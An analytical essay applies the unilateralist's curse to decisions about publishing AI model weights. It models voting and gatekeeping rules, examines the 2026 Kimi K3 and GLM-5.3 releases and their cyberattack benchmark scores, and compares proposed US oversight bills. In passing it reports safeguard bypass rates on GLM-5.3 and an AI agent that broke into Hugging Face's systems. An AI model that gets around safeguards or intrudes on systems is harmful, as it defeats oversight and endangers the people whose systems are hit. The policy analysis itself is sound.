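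Extra scrutiny can come from within each developer instead of from a committee that covers the whole industry. Sah and Stiglitz showed in 1985 that organisations can combine the two arrangements by having several units that can each approve a project, with several layers of approval inside each unit. If each of five developers requires two independent reviewers to agree, the chance of a mistaken release at V* = −1 falls from 57.8 to 12 per cent, and the chance of a missed one at V* = +1 is 0.2 per cent. With three reviewers each, the figures are 2 and 1.1 per cent, which is better than the majority vote. However, that takes 15 reviewers instead of five, and colleagues who rely on the same test results are unlikely to be independent.

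### When the estimates share their faults

The vote's advantage over a single decider depends on the voters making different mistakes. If any two developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the vote's score drops from 0.35 to 0.31 and the average estimate's score drops from 0.36 to 0.32. Five developers who each act alone improve from 0.21 to 0.25, while a single decider stays at 0.28. The choice of rule then matters roughly half as much. At a correlation of 1, everyone has the same estimate and all these rules score 0.28, except the threshold rule, whose best margin would be zero.

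Agreement among the voters can be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* points out that the usual theory of collective verdicts assumes independent judgements, and examines courts where somebody may have captured the judges. A unanimous vote to convict is hard to trust in such a court, because captured judges would produce it too. The best rule in that model is to acquit when all the judges vote to convict, and to convict when a few dissent, as the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, did. The model doesn't imply the same rule for AI releases, but five approvals that all rest on one flawed test are little more evidence of safety than a single approval.

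A shared bias harms the vote more than a shared random error does. If all five developers overrate every release by 0.5, a majority approves a release with V* = −1 in 17.5 per cent of cases instead of 3.1 per cent. An unbiased outsider with an ordinary error would approve it in 15.9 per cent. The vote still misses fewer good releases, so it scores higher overall, with 0.32 against the outsider's 0.28. If the bias grows to 1, the vote's score drops to 0.24 and the outsider is the better choice.

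A vote is plausibly biased towards release when only those able to make the release can vote. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some actors will have decided early on that a capability was a bad idea and never developed it, so a vote among the remaining actors leaves these sceptics out. Letting them vote would reduce the bias, and so would including some of the people the release would affect.

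### Developers who ignore the rule

In the discussion so far, everyone obeys the rule. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which one country would not. Five countries could each start a geoengineering project, and four agree to accept the result of a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote too, but intends to go ahead whatever the others decide.

Suppose some of the five actors publish whenever their own estimate is above zero, and the rest follow the rule. A majority still means three votes out of five, and the single decider always follows the rule.

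| Actors who ignore the rule | Majority vote | One decider | Unanimous consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| One | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Two | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Each defection harms the vote more than the single decider, because the vote performs better to begin with. One defector raises the chance of a mistaken release at V* = −1 from 3.1 to 17.1 per cent under the vote, and from 15.9 to 29.2 per cent under one decider. The vote still does better than the single decider at every level of evasion in the table. Expelling the defector from the vote would not change the outcome if three of the other four still had to agree, since the defector releases whenever it favours release, whether or not it has a vote.

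One defector barely changes the single decider's score, for the same reason that two actors acting alone do as well as one. The defector publishes some harmful models, but it also publishes some good ones that the decider would have missed. Under unanimous consent, one defector improves the result. The defector publishes whatever it favours, and the group can't approve anything the defector opposes, so every release depends on the defector's judgement alone. The improvement shows how far a set of vetoes falls short when good and bad releases are equally common, but it is hardly a reason to break rules.

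These averages treat all harms as recoverable losses on one scale. If the worst releases do far more harm than the best do good, defections are much more damaging than the table suggests, and preventing them becomes more important than using every estimate well.

### What one decider would need to bring

In this model, a release authority can match or beat a vote only if it has better information than a single developer or if developers obey it more readily than they would obey a vote.

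The authority would judge as well as a majority vote of five developers if its error had a standard deviation of about 0.53, roughly half that of a single developer. It could achieve this by averaging three or four independent estimates. If it collected the test results of all five developers and weighed them fairly, it could reach an expected value of 0.36, slightly more than the vote. It would then be a single decider in law, drawing on the knowledge of a group. One obstacle, which the 2013 version of the paper notes, is that outsiders sometimes cannot judge a dangerous discovery without learning what its holders are trying to keep secret.

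Better information does not by itself justify sole control. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich explain in a study of committee voting that the best rule weights each member's opinion by their competence. An authority with half a developer's error scores 0.36 on its own, but 0.38 if it also uses the five developers' estimates and gives its own estimate four times the weight of each of theirs.

An authority that all five developers obey scores 0.28, about the same as a vote that two of them ignore. The authority does clearly better only if three or more would ignore the vote. That could happen if the vote were a voluntary agreement and the authority had the force of law. But a law could also make the vote binding, and the authority would then lose this advantage.

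Bostrom and colleagues compare their case for deferring to others with an argument by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz holds that a person or institution normally has authority over people if following its directives would help them do what they already have reason to do better than relying on their own judgement would. A single decider meets this test if five developers would otherwise each act alone, but not if they could hold a vote that most of them would respect. In the first case, the developers all want to avoid harmful releases and would be better at avoiding them if they obeyed the decider.

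The model also leaves out competitive pressure. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally, so the size of the harm does not affect either one's choice between leading and following. A single planner who cares about everyone's welfare has no rival to beat and takes the full harm into account. One decider would remove this pressure as well as the curse, a benefit that the scores above do not include. A binding vote would also stop a developer from gaining an edge by moving first, provided that members did not vote for releases to protect their own position in the race.

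## Did AI releases in 2026 follow the pattern?

Two open-weight releases in the summer of 2026 ended as the model of the curse predicts, since one willing company was enough each time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, published those of GLM-5.3 in August, while the leading American developers kept their strongest models closed. The reasons behind the releases fit the model of the curse less well, because the developers did not have equally strong models, had money and national policy at stake, and could see much of one another's work.

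### Kimi K3

Moonshot opened K3 to users of its own service on 16 July. Within days demand exceeded its computing capacity and, as Krywko reports, it stopped accepting new subscriptions. The company had also promised to publish the weights, and its Hugging Face page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), showed a countdown to 27 July.

Four days before that date, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models, published a preliminary assessment of K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) relied on two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks, each starting from a real flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The score depends on how far a model gets towards taking control of the target. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared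 with 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. The first 17 steps are less than half of the work, because the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed explains. K3 finished the whole attack once in its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it six and seven times out of ten.

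The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself once somebody directs it and gives it initial access. They added that their test network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. The sample was also very small, and one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

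K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but the public versions have them on. The American models were far more capable than K3, but an ordinary customer could use all of K3's capability and only part of theirs.

The institutes made no recommendation about publishing the weights, and Moonshot kept to its date. The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Few individuals own the hardware to run a model of that size, but they can rent it from cloud companies.

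### The gap in months

AISI also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, matches an open-weight model with closed models that had similar results and counts the months between their release dates. Recent open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

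The two ends of the newer range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse.

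AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had only a few simulated networks. A model that stalls halfway may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may fail to follow a long plan. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap is probably a little smaller than measured. Counting from release dates introduces another error, since a company may have used a closed model internally for some time before releasing it.

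CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and got a similar result. The model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on cyber tasks, and with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability. On these figures, open-weight models took less time to catch up in hacking than in overall ability.

AISI warned that its study could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. GLM-5.3 resolved much of that uncertainty. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a measurement for the research group Epoch AI, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks and places it level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch combines test results in its own index, so this slightly higher figure does not mean the gap has widened since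 July.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks to complete security checks and strengthen the safeguards. In a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen, the AI governance researcher Gabriel Wagner said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

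GLM-5.3 became better at hacking than Z.ai intended. On the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and only extended the later stages of training, during which cyber ability grew faster than it had expected. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws. The model also more than doubled its predecessor's score for exploiting them, which the company had not intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

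| Model | Weights public | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No | 78.0% |

The best score of any model with public weights more than doubled in about ten weeks. GLM-5.3 also found known flaws slightly more often than Mythos 5 on the CyberGym benchmark, at 84.5 per cent against 83.8 per cent. Mythos 5 remained well ahead at turning flaws into attacks, completing 247 of 869 tasks, with six hours for each, while GLM-5.3 completed 130.

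Outside testers agreed about GLM-5.3's rank. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as Irregular's best result so far from an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for Anthropic. Simple methods bypassed them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never bypassed the safeguards on the protected Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models. However, the two government institutes had reported a similar weakness in K3.

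Moonshot was more cautious with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it introduced the model on 24 October, it said that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and it planned to publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) gives the company's own test results: 81.0 per cent for K3.1 Pro and 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. Even the weakened model did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot had slowed the growth of hacking ability in its published models but not stopped it.

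The company also stated a general aim of not publishing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could publish weights as capable as the best hosted model, including abilities that the hosted model's owner keeps from most customers. The limit would also rise whenever a company improved its closed models.

### Did the least worried developer decide?

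Outsiders can see a company's decision but not the estimate behind it. A developer that publishes may worry less about attackers than its rivals do, or it may worry as much but expect the release to do more good. Z.ai seems closer to the second case, since it considered GLM-5.3 dangerous enough to delay, then published it, arguing that advanced defensive tools should not belong only to the customers of a few closed companies. In the unilateralist's curse model, both attitudes produce a high estimate of V*, so the most favourable estimate may still have determined whether GLM-5.3 was released.

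Other developers objected to releasing weights of this kind. On 17 August, before the GLM-5.3 weights were out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the model's launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably make the threat much worse. OpenAI had signed the July letter against restricting open-weight models, which suggests that it objected to particular capabilities rather than to openness itself. Z.ai released the weights anyway, and OpenAI had no means of preventing it.

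It is harder to tell why American companies refused to publish their models' weights. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 matched GLM-5.2 on different cyber tests, and Anthropic had already been offering both for months when Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June. Anthropic may have kept their weights closed because it judged that publishing them would be dangerous, but it may also have wanted to keep selling access to them.

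The developers were also less isolated than the actors in the formula. Anyone could read the joint assessment of K3 before the weights came out, and its findings on the gap between K3 and the American models may have reassured Moonshot. Baptista and Chen point out that the language Z.ai used to describe its early-access plan echoed Anthropic's scheme for giving selected defenders access to Mythos. Z.ai did not adopt Anthropic's policy, but seeing a rival's caution may have contributed to the two-week delay.

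### Commercial and national motives

Moonshot had a practical reason to let other firms run K3, because it was short of computing capacity and US export controls on advanced chips make that shortage worse. Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher whom Krywko quotes, also sees widespread use as a way for a smaller company to gain influence. Moonshot can also earn money from that use. Its licence lets people use, change and distribute the model, but TechInformed reports that certain businesses that sell access to K3 must first make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

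National policy also favored open releases. At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping called for open source, collaboration and sharing in AI. The Beijing city government advertised K3 as the world's largest open-source model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). This doesn't prove that officials influenced Moonshot's decision, but a Chinese company that published its weights could expect approval at home.

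That approval may not last. In October the government proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding security flaws. Moonshot announced its weaker K3.1 Pro about a week later. The company may have been cautious because of concern about attacks, the draft rules or both.

The model of the curse can include such motives. Let b be a company's own gain from publishing, on the same scale as V*. The company publishes when V* plus its error plus b is above zero. For a company that earns its money from closed models, b is negative.

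Suppose a harmful release has V* = −1 and the companies' errors have a standard deviation of 1. If four companies can publish and none has a private interest, the chance that at least one does so is 49.9 per cent. If instead one company would gain 1 from publishing and the other three would each lose 2, the chance is still about 50 per cent, because the first publishes half the time and the others almost never do.

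The two situations call for different remedies, although an outsider would see one company publishing and three holding back in both. In the group without private interests, leaving the decision to a single company reduces the chance of a mistake to 15.9 per cent. In the other group, the three closed companies add almost nothing to the risk, and the chance of a mistake would still be 50 per cent without them.

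The events of 2026 probably lie between these cases. Moonshot and Z.ai both had commercial reasons to publish, and both gave public-spirited ones. Moonshot argued that open weights help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. That argument may be both sincere and commercially convenient, as may the safety arguments of companies that sell closed models.

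### Does one company's release make another's restraint pointless?

K3 lagged so far behind at building attacks that its release did not cancel out the effect of the American companies' withholding. The developers' models are closer substitutes if one allows for a delay of some months. Fasano and colleagues judged that by late August a model with public weights had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

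At first only one or two closed companies have a new capability, but others get it within months, so N grows. By holding back in April, Anthropic could determine whether it would be the one to publish the capability and how soon the capability would become public, but not whether it would become public at all.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, argues in its essay *Model Panic* that controlling access to one model does not control the capability. It cites two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, that obtained results comparable to those of Mythos within weeks by running several older open-weight models in parallel. However, the firms examined software in which Mythos had already found flaws, which may be easier than searching without that knowledge. The later test results also suggest that restraint had some effect, since even GLM-5.3 lagged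 well behind Mythos 5 in building attacks.

Restraint gives people time, and its value depends on how they use that time. In a hypothetical example, a published capability would cause 10 units of harm a month for two years, or 240 units in all. If a rival publishes an equivalent model after five months, the first company's restraint prevents 50 units. If defenders also use those five months to repair enough software to reduce the later harm by 30 per cent, restraint prevents another 57 units, for a total of 107, or about 45 per cent of the harm. A full estimate would also subtract the loss from delaying the benefits of publication.

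For this reason, AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders used some of it in 2026. Those with restricted access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 security flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Finding a flaw only helps once someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix, so the number overstates the protection gained. If the gap keeps shrinking, there will be less time to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes.

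The companies' choices may also affect how fast rivals catch up. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why K3 was strong in general but weak in cyberattacks. Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced attacks, so the copied material would have contained few of them. If the accusation is true, the hosted model helped a competitor build a substitute, but its filters kept part of the dangerous ability out of that substitute. Such filters cannot keep that ability from competitors for long, since Z.ai says it developed GLM-5.3's cyber skills through its own training.

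### Were the releases mistakes?

Opposition from other developers does not prove that a release was a mistake. Even in the idealised model, five developers will disagree more often than not about a beneficial release with V* = +1.

A release that only one developer supports is more worrying, but it can still be good. The comparison of decision rules assumed that good and bad releases are equally common, and that developers' errors are independent and as large as the typical stakes. Under those assumptions, if exactly one of four developers favours a release, it has a 6/32 chance of being good, or about 19 per cent. The chance could be much higher for K3, because the American companies were refusing to release their own, stronger models.

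There is little evidence about actual harm. In August, researchers at the firm Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions the attack but doesn't name the model behind the agents. The attack happened before Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found experimentally that GLM-5.3 could reliably attack recent versions of a widely used browser before the latest security fixes had reached users. Their experiments show that the danger is real, but they don't show how often criminals act on it. An attacker with a working exploit still has to get victims to the point where it can be used against them.

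In early autumn, more than a month after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little had visibly changed. He also suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He wrote this before a wave of critical security flaws in popular software that some people called Black October. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. A rise in reported flaws can mean either that attackers have more to work with or that defenders are finding flaws first.

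There is also some evidence that publishing weights has benefits. When one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed American models had made them refuse to help. Z.ai also says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. That is a weaker argument for publishing weights, since Z.ai could have run the same searches on its own servers.

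These cases are not enough to determine whether V* was positive or negative for either release. Most of the evidence concerns GLM models and is of little use for judging K3. The evidence also covers only the first few months after publication, and the weights will remain available long after that to attackers and defenders who learn to use them better.

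## What is the case for one release authority?

OpenAI could not stop Z.ai from publishing the GLM-5.3 weights. A release authority could have, provided that Z.ai fell within its reach, because no developer could release a model above a certain level of capability without its approval. The strongest argument for creating one has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can undo the release of dangerous model weights.
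2. Several developers are able to make such a release.
3. They differ in their judgement of whether it would do more good than harm.
4. Voluntary restraint fails as soon as one developer defects.
5. Therefore one body should decide for all of them.

The unilateralist's curse supports only part of the case for one release authority. It explains why several developers with differing judgements will release too much, even if they all mean well. It doesn't show that there are several such developers, that released weights can't be recalled or that voluntary agreements break down, which each need separate evidence. The case also depends on the unstated premise that one body would work better than other ways of restraining developers.

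### What a release puts out of a government's reach

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, if it could help build another model that does, or if somebody could modify it to do either.

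Barnett's main reason is that training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, but a cluster of a few can run the finished model. While a developer keeps the weights to itself, a government has to watch only a small number of large data centres, but after a release it would have to watch every small cluster in the world. If a developer shared the weights only with a limited group, he thinks the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading, but could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

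This argument is about keeping a choice open, and it would hold without the curse, because a developer with no rivals would also have reason to wait. Suppose a release is equally likely to be worth +4 or −3. Its average value is +0.5, so a developer that had to choose today should release. But if a year of testing would reveal the true value, waiting and then releasing only in the good case is worth 2 on average, minus any value lost to the delay.

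The example assumes that a year of testing would settle the matter. Barnett doubts that it would, because benchmarks often miss important capabilities and nobody knows how to measure whether a system could build a catastrophically dangerous successor by itself. He concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal. If he is right about testing, a release authority might hold a model back for a year and know little more at the end.

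### How many developers, and how well can they judge?

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal oversight, counts roughly five frontier laboratories, but that number could rise quickly. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In two years, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 at the lower rate, which would still require a large company, and about 28 at the higher rate.

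More developers make the curse worse, which strengthens the case for a release authority until there are too many developers to regulate. An authority that can license five companies could not find everyone who owns 28 chips, and Barnett accepts that controls based on computing power would eventually stop working.

Two of Armstrong's examples show how developers' judgement can fail where disasters are rare or regulation is weak, as he expected with future AI. In the first, when critics challenged scientists who were making flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them, the scientists relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. Scientists had developed these checks for ordinary research problems, and there was no reason to think they suited a rare catastrophe. In the second, governments in the 1920s could not regulate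 pollution effectively, so nobody was there to catch the mistake of the designer who put lead in petrol.

Armstrong concludes that actors in such fields should take extra care, not that they should answer to a central body. His reasoning still favours creating one, because less would then depend on each company's own judgement. But where regulation is known to be corrupt, badly run or under the industry's influence, he puts the responsibility back on the companies.

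He also thinks small companies need to worry less about the curse than large ones, because governments can more easily regulate a small company's product after its release. Open weights are an exception because no company, small or large, can recall them once they are published. An authority would therefore have to choose which models to cover by what they can do, not by the size of their developer.

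### Does voluntary restraint fail at the first defector?

The usual case against voluntary restraint is that companies cannot be trusted. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations. The signatories welcomed AI companies' recent promises of transparency but argued that the companies decide how far such promises go. They wanted government to set binding standards instead.

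The unilateralist's curse would be a reason for a single release authority even if every company were honest. A voluntary agreement restrains only the developers that join it, and the developer that sees the most value in releasing is the most likely to stay out.

An agreement can still reduce the risk when one developer defects. With five developers and a harmful release with V* = −1, the chance that somebody publishes is 57.8 per cent if each follows its own estimate. If four of them keep a promise not to publish and the fifth decides for itself, the chance drops to 15.9 per cent, the same as with a single decider. That figure holds only if the fifth developer is no more optimistic than the rest. If it overrates releases by 1, the chance is 50 per cent even if the other four keep their promises.

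The fourth premise is therefore too strong. It is more accurate to say that voluntary restraint leaves the decision to whoever is least willing to hold back. In 2026 that meant Moonshot and Z.ai, whose commercial position gave them more reason to publish than the American companies had.

### Why should developers obey one body?

Bostrom and colleagues propose in their 2013 paper that actors should defer to existing laws and customs wherever the curse would be lifted if everyone did so. They observe that laws often lift the curse by giving a particular person or institution authority over a type of decision. They also see a moral reason to promote institutions that make unilateralist situations less common, especially in matters of global importance.

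Joseph Raz's test of authority gives people a reason to accept a single release authority. Under this test, people should treat an authority's directives as binding if doing so helps them act on reasons they already have. For example, pilots near a busy airport all have reason to avoid a collision, but each sees only part of the sky, so they are more likely to avoid one by obeying the controller than by choosing their own routes.

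Developers likewise have reason not to release a model that does more harm than good, whether or not they care about that reason. Raz's test can therefore also justify authority over a company that mainly wants profit. His argument applies to more developers than the curse does, because the curse concerns actors who already want what is best for everyone.

Developers benefit from a single authority only if they treat its decisions as binding. A developer that obeyed only when it agreed would still be following its own estimate. A developer may believe that the authority is wrong about a particular model, and may sometimes be right. But the developer with the most favourable estimate will usually be confident in it, so the curse would return if confidence were enough to justify disobeying.

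A developer's reason to obey also depends on whether the others obey. In the model that compared decision rules, five developers who each acted alone scored 0.21 and a single decider scored 0.28. If four developers ignore the authority, the fifth gains nothing by obeying. The score stays at 0.21 because five estimates can still each lead to a release, with the authority's replacing the fifth developer's. The score rises to 0.28 only once at least four of the five obey. An authority that can't enforce its decisions may therefore fail Raz's test even if its judgement is as good as anyone's.

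The test can also fail where a single developer is far ahead. Suppose no rival has a comparable model and the leader's estimates have half the error of the authority's. The leader would score 0.36 by deciding for itself and 0.28 by obeying the authority. Supporters need a different argument to justify authority over that company, such as that its profits bias its judgement or that other people bear the harm.

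An authority that passes Raz's test may still do worse than a binding majority vote, so his argument is strongest for an authority that uses the developers' own estimates and test results.

### Three designs

"One release authority" can mean three institutions. A national approval office would let many companies develop models but require its consent before any of them released a dangerous one. An international body would apply the same requirement across countries. A single project would go much further by restricting all advanced development to one organisation.

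A single project would remove the unilateralist situation, because only one organisation would have anything to release. But a gate that all developers share also removes it, while leaving them free to build. The two can be compared in the model. Under a gate, a release happens only if at least one developer wants it and the gatekeeper's own estimate is also above zero. If the gatekeeper is as accurate as a developer and its errors are independent, the expected value with N developers is:

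∫ V · φ(V) · Φ(V) · [1 − Φ(−V)^N] dV

Φ(V) is the chance that the gatekeeper approves a release of true value V, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that some developer wants to make it. The results are:

| Arrangement | Expected value | Mistaken release (V* = −1) | Missed release (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, no gate | 0.21 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Five developers, shared gate | 0.30 | 9.2% | 15.9% |
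| Single project, no gate | 0.28 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Single project, with gate | 0.28 | 2.5% | 29.2% |

Five developers behind a shared gate score slightly higher than a single project, because some developer nearly always proposes a good release and the gate stops most of the bad ones. The single project with a gate makes the fewest mistaken releases, which could matter more if the worst releases were catastrophic. But avoiding the curse doesn't require four of the five developers to close, since all five could make even fewer mistaken releases if the gate required two independent reviewers to agree. They would then make a mistaken release 1.5 per cent of the time and miss a good one 29.2 per cent of the time.

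The case for a single project has to rest on other dangers. A single project would end the race between developers and leave thieves fewer places to steal weights from. Barnett adds that development itself is a concern, because training normally leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and no known method can prove to an outsider that a developer has deleted them all. He therefore thinks preventing the training of a catastrophically dangerous model is much safer than containing one that exists.

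If he is right, starting a training run can itself endanger other people, and any developer with enough chips can start one alone. The curse would then apply to training as well as release, which would justify shared control over training but not limiting development to a single developer. Under Barnett's plan, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would undermine the limit. People could keep using existing models, and no single organisation would take over development.

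A ban is stricter than requiring approval, because nobody can approve a good release. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports on a September bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. In the model, never releasing scores zero. Supporters of the ban would reply that the model assumes good and bad releases are equally common and equally large, and that they don't believe this is true of superintelligence.

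### The American bills

The United States already had voluntary pre-release review in 2026, under an executive order. Developers cannot easily defer to a reviewing body unless they know its standards. In August, five Democratic senators complained about how the review worked. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, calls the administration's oversight unpredictable and its standards for judging national security risk opaque.

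By 4 December, Congress had three bills before it that would put oversight into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

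| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What triggers review | A planned release | Outside verification, and serious incidents (July version) | Planned use inside the company or release outside it |
| Is prior approval needed? | Yes, under a licence | No licensing, and no binding federal safety standards | Models must meet government safety standards |
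| Can the government block release? | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Yes, by decision of the Commerce Secretary |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the kind of release authority that the unilateralist's curse would justify. Under a licence, the weights stay private until somebody approves their release, so delay or indecision keeps them private. If the government can only block releases, delay lets the release go ahead. This matters little for a hosted model, which a regulator can still order off the market, but it matters a great deal for open weights, because an order issued even a day after release achieves almost nothing.

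Parts of the FRONTIER Act suit hosted models better than open weights for the same reason. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, announced the original version on 23 July. That version would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the outside verifiers and receive reports of critical safety incidents, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). These incidents included the theft of weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. Such reports help a regulator learn, but some would describe harm that nobody could reverse.

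Blocking a model could also have been slow. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports the Obernolte-Trahan proposal, says that if a verifier judged a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court. A judge would then have made the final decision, possibly after the weights were public.

Using private verifiers could bring the curse back. At V* = −1, one verifier as accurate as a developer would wrongly approve a release 15.9 per cent of the time. If a developer could try five independent verifiers and needed only one approval, it would get a wrong approval 57.8 per cent of the time, the same rate as if five developers had each acted alone. A regulator can prevent this by assigning the verifier itself or by counting every refusal. The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by having government staff do the testing.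 The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessment might also be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

The institute warns that a release gate's effectiveness is limited by the capacity of the government testing agency, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If the agency fell behind, it would have to delay good releases or approve some without adequate testing.

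The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating development. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Justifying these powers requires an argument like Barnett's, that a model can endanger outsiders before anyone releases it, because the danger of a mistaken release is not enough by itself.

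The SAFE AI Act's timetable is a weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tests. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download models stronger than today's closed ones well before those measures take effect.

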